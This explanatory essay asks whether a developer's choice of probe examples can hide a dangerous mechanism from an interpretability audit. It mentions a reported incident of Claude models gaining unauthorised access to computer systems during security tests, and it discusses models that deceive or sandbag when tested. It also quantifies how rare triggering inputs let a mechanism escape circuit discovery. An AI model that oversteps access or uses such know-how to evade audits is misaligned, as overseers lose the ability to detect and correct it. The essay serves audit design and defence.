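# Can a developer hide a dangerous mechanism by choosing the examples an interpretability audit uses?

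## How an interpretability audit uses example inputs

In an interpretability audit, an auditor inspects the inside of an AI model. Most tests of a language model are black-box tests, in which the tester types something in and judges the answer. An interpretability audit needs white-box access, which means access to the numbers inside the model as well, because the auditor wants to find the mechanism of a given behaviour, the internal computation that produces it. Auditors look inside because a model could pass every ordinary test and still contain a mechanism for deceiving its users or for deliberately underperforming when tested. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a survey of the field by 29 researchers, lists both among the dangers that black-box testing may miss.

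Auditors run inputs through the model and record what happens inside. The collection of inputs is called the probe dataset, though some researchers, including Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) in *Certified Circuits*, call it a "concept dataset". The company that built the model is often best placed to choose the inputs, and it could choose ones that keep a dangerous mechanism out of the auditor's findings. An honest developer could also do this by accident.

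### Weights, activations and circuits

A language model computes its output using weights, which are numbers set during training that stay the same for every input. The intermediate results of that computation are called activations, and they change with the input. The weights encode everything the model can do. But researchers have no general method for reading mechanisms directly from the weights of a large model, so in practice they rely on activations, which exist only for inputs that someone has run through the model.

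Researchers divide the model's arithmetic into components to make it manageable. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, the usual components are attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and MLP blocks, which transform the information at a single position. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses a finer division and traces mechanisms through single neurons. A connection, or edge, runs from the output of one component to the input of a later one. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that is tiny by today's standards and that interpretability researchers have used as a test case for years.

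A circuit is a small set of components in this network, together with the connections between them, that researchers believe implements a mechanism. Circuit discovery is any procedure that takes a model and a probe dataset and returns a circuit.

### From examples to a circuit

The standard teaching case is indirect object identification, which *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied in GPT-2 small. The task is to complete sentences such as "When Ana and Tom sat down to dinner, Tom passed the salt to", where the right answer is "Ana". The paper tested the model on 100,000 sentences of this type, generated from 15 templates, and the model gave the right name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3% of them.

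The researcher starts by choosing a behaviour that the model performs reliably and collecting inputs that show it, called clean inputs. The researcher then makes an altered version of each one. For this task, Hanna and colleagues replace the second mention of the giver with a third name, as in "Luis passed the salt to". The sentence is still grammatical, but neither Ana nor Tom is now the obvious recipient.

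The altered sentence is a source of replacement activations. To find out whether a connection matters, a researcher runs the clean sentence but feeds that one connection the activation it had on the altered sentence. If the model's preference for "Ana" collapses, the connection was carrying something the task needs. This is activation patching. Repeating it for 32,491 connections on every example is slow, and larger models have far more connections, so Hanna and colleagues proposed a shortcut called edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG, which estimates all the effects together. For a connection $e$ from component $u$ to component $v$, the score on one example is

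$$s(e) = (z'_u - z_u)\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\partial L\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{K}(x - x')\right)}{\partial z_v}$$

The bracket in front is the difference between $u$'s output on the altered input ($z'_u$) and on the clean one ($z_u$). The rest is a gradient, which measures how steeply the model's error $L$ rises or falls as the input to $v$ changes. EAP-IG averages this slope over $K$ blends of the altered sentence $x'$ and the clean sentence $x$, from mostly altered to fully clean. Hanna and colleagues settled on five blends. An older version of the method took the slope only at the clean sentence, so it could give an important connection a score near zero if the slope there was close to zero. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* replaces the gradient step with a different rule. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that compares such methods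 on common tasks, found attribution methods among the best at locating circuits.

Each connection now has one score per example. The procedure averages those scores over the whole probe dataset, ranks the connections, and keeps the smallest top-ranked set that recovers enough of the model's performance on test examples not used for scoring. Enough generally means at least 80%, according to *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026). Hanna and colleagues aim for circuits with 1 to 2% of the connections, or a few hundred in GPT-2 small.

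Averaging scores across examples can hide rare mechanisms. Suppose a probe dataset has 1,000 examples, and one connection scores 2.0 on ten of them and zero on the rest. Its average is 0.02. A connection that scores 0.1 on every example ranks five times higher, and the cut-off may well keep the second and drop the first. Rai and colleagues point out that averaging treats all the examples as instances of one computation, and that the usual workflow has no step for checking this. Sharkey and colleagues make a related criticism, citing evidence that a circuit can approximate a model's average performance on a dataset while poorly describing what the model does on any individual input.

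### Measuring what the circuit keeps

The test at the end measures faithfulness: how much of the full model's behaviour remains when only the circuit is left working. Everything outside the circuit receives its activations from the altered input, and the researcher looks at how well the crippled model still performs. The usual formula, which Mueller and colleagues and Rai and colleagues both use, is

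$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ measures the behaviour. For the salt sentence, it is the score the model gives to "Ana" as the next word minus the score it gives to "Tom", averaged over the dataset. $C$ is the circuit, $G$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the "empty circuit", in which every component runs on altered activations. A result of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means that it does no better than the empty circuit. The result can also be above 1 or below 0, since a circuit can do better than the full model or worse than the empty circuit.

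Wang and colleagues measured an average lead of 3.56 for the right name in the full GPT-2 small. Their circuit of 26 attention heads came within 0.46 of that, so $m(C)$ is 3.10. If the altered sentences leave the two names level, $m(\varnothing)$ is 0 and $f$ = 3.10 / 3.56, which means the circuit keeps about 87% of the behaviour.

Suppose somebody had instead chosen altered sentences in which the right name still had a lead of 1.00. With the other two figures unchanged, $f$ would be 2.10 / 2.56, or 0.82, even though the model is the same. Mueller and colleagues write that the altered input "defines the task to a large extent". In their example, if the alteration swaps in a random name, the resulting circuit is for telling the right name from a random name, which is a different skill from producing the right name unprompted. An auditor who checks only the clean inputs in a probe dataset therefore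 misses the altered inputs, which also determine the result.

Mueller and colleagues also note that researchers use the word "faithfulness" for two separate goals: finding the parts that help with a task, and finding every part that affects it, including parts that hold the behaviour back. They propose a separate measure for each. An auditor looking for an undesirable behaviour will usually want to find every part, because the danger also depends on the components that currently suppress the behaviour.

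### Who chooses the examples

The developer may supply the probe dataset, the two sides may agree on it, or the auditor may draw it alone.

Having the developer supply the examples is easy, and they can include material that no outsider has, such as logs of training and internal use. But it also leaves the auditor most dependent on what the developer chooses to show. Reviews of written evidence have the same weakness. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), who work with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined a safety argument by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They based their review solely on the internal version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic could veto the review's publication or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, but the reviewers could assess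 only the evidence Anthropic gave them.

Several assessments now starting at OpenAI are closer to an agreement. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced that the company would take in staff from the outside groups Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working for four months under "scoped rules of access", with the right to explain publicly what limited its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (November 2026) gives more detail and shows that a developer can still choose much of the material under an agreement. Transluce's staff will see "select" internal evaluations and a large number of transcripts. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce may also run some of its own tests on the models available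 to it, and it will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI turned down.

Most of this work concerns the models' behaviour and training records, but Goodfire, an interpretability company, studies model internals. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms from OpenAI that provide for Goodfire's researchers to do this on site. The main audience for the results is OpenAI's own staff, and Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Still, outside specialists are now examining the internals of a leading developer's models, so who picks their inputs is now a practical question.

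If the auditor alone chooses the examples, the developer cannot tailor them. Mueller and colleagues run their benchmark's public ranking in a similar way. Entrants develop their methods on published examples and then upload their circuits, which the organisers' system scores on a private test set. For the indirect object task, that set contains names and objects that do not appear in the published examples. However, an outside auditor may not know which inputs matter for a model that the developer has watched for months.

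### Four ways to shape a dataset

Curation means shaping a probe dataset, whether or not anyone intends to mislead. It takes four forms, all of which also occur in ordinary, honest research: selection (setting a rule for which examples to include), editing (changing an example's content), omission (leaving out existing examples that belong in the dataset) and mislabelling (giving an example the wrong answer or category). These forms overlap, since every selection omits something.

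Researchers can hardly avoid selecting inputs. A mechanism for a task the model cannot do is not worth looking for, so for one task, in which GPT-2 small must name the category a word belongs to, Hanna and colleagues dropped the inputs it handled badly and kept 198. Rai and colleagues used only arithmetic problems whose numbers the model processes as single units. Researchers also select the tasks themselves. Sharkey and colleagues criticize "streetlight interpretability", the practice of picking tasks because they are simple to define and study, for giving a misleading impression of how hard an arbitrary task would be.

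In this method, every altered input is an edited copy of a clean one. To study gender bias, for instance, Hanna and colleagues took sentences about nurses and replaced the profession with "man".

A recent case from industry illustrates omission. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. It had found them by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Anthropic had been in a hurry to disclose and had relied on an automated search to choose which transcripts to examine. It later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further case of similar or worse severity.

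Examples are easy to mislabel because people decide which answers count as correct. In the category task, a model that reads "diamonds, and other" should continue with "gems" or "gemstones". If the list of correct answers had included only "gems", then "gemstones" would have counted as an error. Since the measure $m$ compares right answers with wrong ones, the connections responsible for "gemstones" would have received the wrong scores.

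Establishing whether the developer is honest helps an auditor less than one might expect, because if a kind of input is missing from the dataset, the findings have the same gap no matter who left it out or why.

### Finding a mechanism and ruling one out

Some interpretability claims describe a mechanism that somebody found, such as "These 26 attention heads produce this behaviour on sentences of this kind". Other researchers can check this claim by disabling the heads. An absence claim is a statement that the model has no mechanism of a certain kind, and it is what people worried about a dangerous model most want to hear. Sharkey and colleagues treat absence claims as something interpretability might eventually deliver. Developers already make related, hedged claims on other grounds. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* argues that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment in the company's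 models is "very unlikely", citing among other things the company's experience with earlier models and its own alignment assessment.

Circuit discovery supports descriptions of a mechanism much better than claims that a mechanism is absent. Suppose a model has a harmful mechanism that stays idle unless the input contains a particular kind of request, and the probe dataset contains no such request. The mechanism's components then have the same resting value on every example, clean or altered, so $z'_u - z_u$ is zero. The score is therefore zero on every example, whatever the gradient, and so is the average. The mechanism's connections rank at the bottom, and the circuit leaves them out.

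The faithfulness test does not catch the error. The test examples came from the same source and also lack the kind of request that would activate the harmful mechanism, so switching it off changes nothing and the circuit can score a perfect 1. An otherwise identical model without the mechanism would give the same circuit and the same score, so the result is no evidence of which model the auditor has. Even a million more examples of the same type would not change this. If the harmful mechanism shares components with ordinary ones, the circuit may include some of those components, but only in their ordinary role.

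Something like this happened to Wang and colleagues, though the mechanism wasn't harmful and nobody was hiding anything. Their circuit was a good account of the sentences they had used, which all contained the giver's name twice and the recipient's once. When they added a sentence that mentioned the recipient again, GPT-2 small chose the wrong name 23% of the time, up from less than 1%. Some of the heads in the circuit responded to the repeated recipient as well. Wang and colleagues remarked that this pattern was "beyond the analysis", because neither their clean nor their altered sentences contained it.

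An audit can miss a mechanism even when the dataset triggers it. High faithfulness means that a circuit is enough to reproduce a behaviour, but the model may have other ways of producing it. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the heads that normally write the recipient's name, performance fell by only 5% because other heads, which had played a different or smaller part, took over. They proposed a test called completeness, in which the researcher removes the same parts from the circuit and the full model and checks whether the two still behave alike. Their own circuit passed when they removed parts at random but failed when they searched for the parts whose removal made the two differ most.

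An audit could still, in principle, show that a mechanism is absent. Sharkey and colleagues discuss "enumerative safety", the idea that if researchers could split a network into all its components and label each one, even shallow labels might be enough to show that none related to, say, biological weapons. This would not depend on a task dataset containing the request that triggers the mechanism. But it would need much better decomposition methods, and the choice of examples would still matter during labelling, because researchers have commonly labelled components by looking at the dataset examples that activate them most strongly.

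### The argument in numbered steps

The worry about curation can now take the form of an argument:

1. What an interpretability audit finds depends on the examples in the probe dataset.
2. The developer influences which examples those are.
3. A dangerous mechanism may act only on some inputs.
4. The auditor cannot tell, from the examples in hand, which inputs are missing.
5. Therefore a dangerous mechanism can stay out of the findings, by design or by accident, and the audit's result will look just as it would for a model without one.

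An audit's findings depend on its examples because every score is an average over them, but measurement is needed to show how strongly they depend on them in practice. Anani and colleagues report that swapping a few examples for equivalent ones can change a circuit unpredictably, and they offer a way to prove that a given circuit would stay the same after a limited number of such swaps.

The developer's influence over the examples depends on how the audit is arranged, and the developer has little or none if the auditor chooses them alone. Removing that influence stops the developer from deliberately hiding a mechanism this way, but an independent auditor will still miss the mechanism if the examples happen not to include the kind of request that triggers it.

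The step about selective mechanisms is a claim about models, and it would not hold for a dangerous mechanism that acted on nearly every input. Ordinary testing would probably expose such a mechanism, and almost any probe dataset would activate it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* assesses "context-dependent" misalignment separately from the pervasive kind, and lists among its limitations that some forms of misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects.

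The step with the most room for defence is detecting missing inputs. The examples alone rarely show what is absent from them, but an auditor can also have records of how the developer collected them, a sample from elsewhere to compare them with, or a list of requests that the developer refused. In August 2026, while assembling material to hand over to METR, Anthropic discovered the transcripts that its first search had missed.

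## How much the choice of examples changes the findings

Several groups have measured how much an interpretability finding changes when the model stays the same and only the examples differ. New examples of the same type mostly change minor parts of a circuit, but rewording the task sometimes produces a circuit that fails on the original wording. Rare inputs are the worst case, because averaging over examples can hide them.

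### Early evidence from single neurons

The oldest results concern labels for single neurons. To find out what a neuron responds to, a researcher can run many sentences through a model, take the ten that activate the neuron most, and look for what they have in common. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues did this for BERT, a 2018 language model, using four collections of text (*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, 2021). On questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 in the last layer seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs. On Wikipedia passages, its top sentences described dated events, such as a wartime air battle or a band signing a contract. On novels, they showed people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. A researcher using only one of these collections would have labeled the neuron confidently, but the label would have depended on which collection they used.

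Other neurons behaved the same way, averaging 2.5 distinct patterns each across the four collections. Two annotators agreed that there was a pattern in 80% of the top-ten lists for neurons, against 14% of lists of randomly drawn sentences. They also agreed on a pattern in 82% of the lists for random directions, which are arbitrary weighted mixtures of neurons, so a pattern in a neuron's list is not good evidence that the neuron means something. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the patterns in random directions partly by the narrowness of each collection and partly by the way BERT represents sentences. Similar sentences get similar activations, so the ten sentences at the far end of almost any direction will resemble one another.

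*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar comparison on a model that classifies photographs of scenes. The researchers explained the model twice, once with 19,733 labelled images from the ADE20k dataset and once with 10,103 from Pascal. Of 123 neurons, 60 received very different labels. Neuron 239, for example, was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. The explanations of the model's decisions also differed. The concepts that best explained the answer "hockey arena" included grandstand, goal and ice rink with ADE20k, but were plaything and road with Pascal.

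This kind of explanation can only use concepts that somebody has labelled in the images, and it depends on how common each concept is. For example, dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images but 0.5% of ADE20k images. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using probe images that resemble the model's training data. An outside auditor can do this only if the developer discloses what that data was.

The examples in these two comparisons were not chosen to mislead. In *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, Brown and Kvinge (2021) showed that deliberately changing the concept examples can radically change the explanation such a tool gives.

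Many scores that an auditor could use to catch a bad description of a neuron are unreliable. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 scores of how well a description fits a neuron. They started with concepts that described a neuron correctly, along with labels marking which examples contain the concept. They then removed half of those labels at random, or added false ones at random until there were twice as many. A sound score should fall in both cases, but only five did so reliably.

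In one very common check, people look at the inputs that activate a neuron most and judge whether the description fits them. This check never detected the added labels, because a description that is too broad still fits those inputs. If a neuron responds to cats and dogs, for example, its top inputs are all animals as well as pets, so "animal" scores as well as "pet". Most of the failures came from rare concepts. In simulations where the concept was present in more than 10% of inputs, every score except this one could detect the added labels. An auditor looking for a rarely used mechanism will be working with rare concepts, on which most of these scores fail.

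### Fresh examples of the same kind

Circuit discovery averages scores over a sample of inputs, so its results have a sampling error, much as an opinion poll does. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, set this out formally. Let $S(e, x, x')$ be the effect of connection $e$ on one clean input $x$ and its altered version $x'$. What a researcher wants to know is the average effect over the whole population $\mathcal{D}$ of such pairs. What the researcher can compute is the average over the $n$ pairs in the dataset:

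$$\mu_e = \mathbb{E}_{(x,x')\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[S(e,x,x')\big] \qquad\qquad \hat\mu_e = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} S(e,x_i,x'_i)$$

A dataset can therefore give misleading results in two ways. The sample may be unlucky, so that $\hat\mu_e$ is far from $\mu_e$, which adding more examples will fix. Or the examples may come from the wrong population, so that $\mu_e$ itself is the wrong number and adding more examples only makes the estimate of it more precise.

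Méloux and colleagues first measured how much the effect of a single connection varies from input to input. In GPT-2 small, where they could compute the effects exactly, the standard deviation was often about half the mean. With the fast approximation that most researchers use, it was often larger than the mean. Averaging over many inputs greatly reduces this variation. If the standard deviation equals the mean, an average over 1,000 inputs has a standard error of about 3% of the mean. But each connection is either selected or left out, so one that barely qualifies in one sample may be left out in the next.

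To see how this affects whole circuits, they used the bootstrap, a standard statistical method, to build 100 new datasets by drawing examples from the original at random with replacement. Each new dataset repeats some examples and leaves out roughly 37% of the originals. They ran circuit discovery on each dataset and compared the circuits by their Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average index across three language models and three tasks was 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with that index share about 72% of their connections.

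Some of this instability may come from the circuits being tiny. In one of the larger models tested, a version of Llama with about a billion parameters, the circuits for indirect object identification had between 3 and 12 connections. If two six-connection circuits differ in one connection, their overlap is only 5/7, or 0.71. Many of the circuits also reproduced the model's behavior poorly. Under the bootstrap, the circuit's answer differed from the full model's on 44% of inputs on average.

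Even so, Rai and colleagues got nearly the same figure from much larger circuits that mostly reproduced the model's behaviour well. When they split the examples of one task variant into two halves and ran discovery on each, the circuits had an overlap of 0.58, compared with 0.026 for two random sets of connections of that size. So the procedure finds something real, but a good part of any single circuit depends on which examples were in the sample.

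Better scoring can reduce this. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, trace part of the trouble to EAP-IG, which multiplies a connection's total change in activation by an average slope. Their replacement, called CEAP, multiplies the slope at each step by the change in activation during that step:

$$s_{\text{CEAP}} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a}\,\big(a^{k+1}-a^{k}\big)$$

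Here $M$ is the measure of behaviour, $a$ is one activation, and $x^0$ to $x^K$ are the blends running from the altered input to the clean one. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 0.9 in the first of two steps, with a slope of 2, and from 0.9 to 1.0 in the second, with a slope of 0. This changes the output by 1.8, which is the value CEAP gives. EAP-IG multiplies the total change of 1.0 by the average slope of 1 and gives 1.0, so it underestimates the connection's effect. Wu and colleagues drew four samples of 1,000 examples from a pool of about 10,000 and found that CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more.

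Sampling error is an auditor's smallest concern, because the auditor can measure it independently by resampling the dataset and rerunning circuit discovery. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that a circuit should count as stable only if its average overlap across at least 100 resamples is above 0.8. The test is worth running, but it can't show whether the dataset represents the population. If a developer's dataset lacks some kind of input, every resample will lack it too, and the circuit may still look stable.

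### Different wordings of the same task

Changing the wording changes the population, and here the published results seem at first to disagree.

Wu and colleagues took 1,000 examples of a task, written in several sentence templates, and identified the circuit for each example separately. One of the tasks was subject-verb agreement, in which the model must continue "The book on the table" with a singular verb. In GPT-2 small, the templates for this task fell into two groups. Circuits within a group had a lot in common but shared almost no connections with circuits from the other group. Circuits also differed between templates in the other tasks the researchers tried and in a second small model.

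They conclude that rewording changes the discovered circuit because the model really does process different templates through different parts. They suggest this happens because the model has learned several redundant procedures where one would do, but they did not test that interpretation directly. As a possible remedy, they tested models that OpenAI researchers had trained to have very few nonzero weights, hoping these would be forced to reuse one circuit. The circuits for different templates overlapped more in these models, but so did circuits for unrelated tasks, so the overlap may only mean that each part was doing more jobs.

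Méloux and colleagues found paraphrasing much less disruptive. Their circuits for paraphrased prompts had an average overlap of 0.799, compared with 0.561 from the bootstrap. Two differences in method may help explain why Wu and colleagues got a different result. Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the subject-verb task, on which Wu and colleagues report the sharpest split, because its prompts were too simple. They also compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, which would smooth out differences between individual prompts.

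An auditor mainly wants to know whether a circuit found on one set of examples still accounts for the model's behaviour on another, and overlap measures this only indirectly. Rai and colleagues tested it directly. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing one feature at a time, such as the number of people in a sentence, the word order, or the position of the item in question. For each variant they found a circuit from 600 prompts, keeping 5% of the model's connections, and measured its faithfulness on 200 other prompts. They then tried each circuit on the other variants. They counted a transfer as a failure only if a circuit from another variant did worse than the variant's own circuit by more than chance variation in the test prompts could explain.

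The researchers compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86, only one circuit did, and in 7, neither did. So in about two thirds of the pairs, at least one circuit did not adequately explain how the model handled a closely related version of the same task.

The size of the failures varied widely. One task lists eight objects in eight boxes and asks what is in one of them. In Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, a circuit found with questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.80 on such questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. A circuit found with questions about the eighth object scored 0.93 on those questions and also handled first-object questions well. (The paper's main text describes one circuit falling from 0.93 to 0.27, but its full results give 0.80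 as the first-object circuit's starting score.) An auditor given only first-object questions would have had a reasonably faithful circuit and no sign that it failed on questions about the eighth object.

At the other extreme, some recorded failures hardly matter. In the same model, the eighth-object circuit was also recorded as failing on questions about the fourth object, although it scored 0.92 and the dedicated circuit scored 0.98. That pair is one of the seven in which neither circuit transferred. A more convincing case is indirect object identification with the names replaced by "Person X" and "Person Y". In all three models, circuits found with ordinary names did worse on these sentences than circuits found with the sentences themselves, and vice versa. In GPT-2 small, the circuit found with ordinary names scored 0.56 on the "Person X" sentences, while the circuit found with those sentences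 scored 0.83.

Not every change of wording matters, since addition and the completion of repeated sequences produced no two-way failures. But Wu and colleagues note that there is no principled way to tell in advance which templates share a circuit, so nobody can yet reliably predict which changes will matter.

### When different circuits do the same work

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues at the Technical University of Darmstadt argue in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) that it is easy to read too much into findings like these. They changed only how common the words in the prompts were. In their copying task, the model sees a run of words, then some distracting words, then the start of the first run again, and must produce the word that came next the first time. Copying doesn't depend on what the words mean, so rare and common words should require the same computation.

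They sorted words into four bands by frequency in the training data and added a mixed control. For each of the five conditions, they ran circuit discovery three times in each of five models from Pythia, a family of open models built for research. This gave 75 circuits. They used an older method called ACDC, which removes connections one by one and keeps those whose removal noticeably changes the output.

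In the largest model, most of the difference between the circuits' connections came from running the procedure again, and very little came from the words. Two circuits from different bands had an average overlap of only 0.366, which made them look specialised, but the average for two circuits from the same band was only 0.385.

In a more telling test, Bayat Makou and colleagues took connections that appeared only in the circuit for one band, such as rare words, and added them to the core of connections common to all five conditions. They then measured how much accuracy improved on that band and on the others. The average improvement on the other conditions was between 81% and 97% of the improvement on the band the connections came from, whereas connections specific to one band should have helped mainly that band. In the four larger models, connections shared by most of the conditions recovered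 at least 99% of the circuits' performance without any band-specific ones.

A negative result like this is informative only if the test could have detected a difference. To check this, the researchers trained small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, either copying from the prompt or recalling a memorised pairing. They confirmed that six of these models used different parts of the network for the two rules, and their tests detected the difference. They also repeated the main comparison on subject-verb agreement and found the same pattern as with copying.

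This is a good argument against treating low overlap as proof of different mechanisms. Rai and colleagues' figures support it. Pairs of circuits that transferred in both directions had a median overlap of 0.54, and those that transferred in only one had 0.55, so an auditor could not have told the two groups apart by comparing connections. The argument also weakens the conclusion that Wu and colleagues draw from their template groups, because that conclusion rests mostly on overlap. They do report one case of a functional difference, in which they patched in a circuit taken from one sentence to push the model towards plural verbs in another, and the model moved towards singular ones. One case is weak support for a general claim, but an overlap of almost zero is also hard to reconcile with the large shared core found in Darmstadt.

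It weakens Rai and colleagues' main result much less, because they tested each circuit on the other variant's examples, which is the kind of test that Bayat Makou and colleagues call for. The two studies also varied different things. A model can use the same procedure to copy rare and common words, but a question about the eighth item in a list may require a step that a question about the first does not. Word frequency still had some practical effect. In the largest Pythia model, circuits found on common words got only 71.7% of rare-word prompts right, while circuits found on rare words got 92.1% of common-word prompts right. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger. That may well be right, but an auditor with the smaller circuit would still be missing connections that the model uses.

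The result of the transfer test also depends on how researchers run it. Many keep all of a component's outgoing connections switched on if even one belongs to the circuit. This looser test raised the apparent accuracy of some circuits by up to 85 percentage points, enough to make an incomplete circuit look complete.

A circuit that is faithful on average can score terribly on individual inputs, as Sharkey and colleagues warn, but this also turns out to be mostly harmless. Wu and colleagues found an input on which the faithfulness score was off by about 20, where a perfect circuit would be off by 0. They argue that such scores usually arise because the circuit's error is divided by the full model's effect, which is very small. Suppose switching from the altered to the clean input moves the full model's output by 0.80 and the circuit's by 0.60. The circuit is off by 0.20, or a quarter of the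 model's effect. If the full model's output moves by only 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21, the gap is still 0.20, but that is 20 times the model's effect. In Wu and colleagues' tests, extreme scores generally occurred on inputs where the full model's output barely changed. An auditor who sees an extreme score on one input should therefore check the undivided gap before suspecting a hidden mechanism.

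### How rare an input can be before averaging hides it

Inputs that trigger a dangerous mechanism might make up only a small share of a developer's dataset. Whether the circuit includes the mechanism then depends on how large that share is.

With equal shares, the news is fairly good. Rai and colleagues deliberately mixed examples of two unrelated tasks, half and half, and ran ordinary circuit discovery on the mixture. These are the faithfulness scores for addition and the box questions in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta:

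| Examples used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on box questions |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Box questions only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit was useless on the other task, but the mixed circuit did well on both. Nearly all its connections came from one or both of the single-task circuits. The results were similar for all ten combinations of task pair and model tested with EAP-IG. An older, cruder attribution method produced some exceptions. In one, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition and 0.08 on the box questions, so it had in effect kept the addition mechanism and lost most of the mechanism for the box questions.

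The averaging did not hide either mechanism, but the result did not show that there were two. An auditor who expected only one could mistake the mixed circuit for a single mechanism, see its high score, and describe the whole circuit as innocent.

With unequal shares, the outcome depends on simple arithmetic. Suppose a connection scores 0.5 on the inputs that trigger a mechanism and 0 on all others. If those inputs make up a share $p$ of the dataset, the connection's average score is $0.5p$. If the circuit keeps connections that average at least 0.02, this one survives only when $p$ is at least 0.02 / 0.5, or 4%. In general, for a connection that scores $a$ on the relevant inputs and a cut-off of $c$, the smallest sufficient share is

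$$p_{\min} = \frac{c}{a}$$

With the cut-off at 0.02, the requirement looks like this for connections of different strengths:

| Score on relevant inputs | Smallest sufficient share | Relevant examples needed in a dataset of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1% | 6 |
| 0.5 | 4% | 24 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 120 |
| 0.05 | 40% | 240 |

Whether an audit finds a connection depends on the share of relevant inputs, not the number. If an auditor has 600 examples, 24 of them relevant, and adds 600 ordinary ones because a larger dataset seems safer, the connection's average halves to 0.01 and the audit misses it.

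An auditor who samples at random also needs a source with a larger share of relevant inputs than the average alone would suggest. If 4% of the inputs in a large source are relevant, a random sample of 600 will contain 24 relevant inputs on average, but nearly half of such samples will contain fewer. To be about 98% sure of getting at least 24, the auditor would need a source in which about 6% of the inputs are relevant.

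Scores can also cancel out when averaged. A connection that scores 0.5 on half the inputs and −0.5 on the other half averages zero, although it matters on every input. So an auditor should ask for the score on each example as well as the average. Rai and colleagues propose grouping inputs by their scores before averaging.

An experiment by Rai and colleagues partly tests this arithmetic. Besides equal mixtures, they tried mixtures that varied each task's share in steps of 10 percentage points, always with 600 examples in total. They compared each mixed circuit with one found on a single task. In Llama-3.1-8B, the mixed circuits did about as well as the single-task circuits on both tasks at every share from 10% to 90%. That fits the calculation for strong connections, since at a share of 10%, a connection that scores 0.5 averages 0.05, well above a cut-off of 0.02.

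In GPT-2 small, the share had to be larger. When the researchers mixed indirect object identification with sequence completion, the circuit reached 88% of the dedicated circuit's faithfulness on indirect objects once those sentences made up 30% of the data, and matched it at 40%. By the table's measure, a connection that needs a 40% share is weak, scoring only 0.05 where it is active. A mechanism has both strong and weak connections, so it would tend to enter the circuit piece by piece as its share of the data grows. At a small share, it might appear as a few strong connections with no visible purpose.

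The comparison is loose because Rai and colleagues kept the top 5% of connections instead of using a fixed cut-off, so the score a connection needed varied with the mixture. They also kept more than the 1 to 2% that Hanna and colleagues aim for. A smaller circuit means a higher cut-off, which a rare mechanism is less likely to reach. An auditor looking for something rare therefore has a reason to start with a large circuit, even though small ones are easier to understand.

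The experiment also tested no mixtures between zero and 10% (60 examples in 600), the range that matters most here. Rai and colleagues warn that discovery may only partly recover a mechanism that a small subset of examples uses, but they did not measure how small the subset must be for this to happen. To find the limit for a particular model, an auditor could take a harmless behaviour with a known circuit, mix its examples into the dataset at 1%, 2% and 5%, and see when the circuit disappears from the findings.

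## Cases in which the audited party shaped the evidence

The argument about curation assumes that a developer influences the evidence an auditor sees. Companies have done this in several documented cases involving cars, social media and AI models. Some did it deliberately, some by mistake, and some under rules that openly let them limit what outsiders saw.

### Deliberate concealment

US regulators test a car's emissions in a laboratory, using a fixed driving schedule that every manufacturer knows in advance. From the 2009 model year to 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised the test and ran the full pollution controls only during it. The regulators had chosen the test, but its results did not show how the cars performed in ordinary driving. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides, according to a notice of violation the Environmental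 Protection Agency issued in September 2015.

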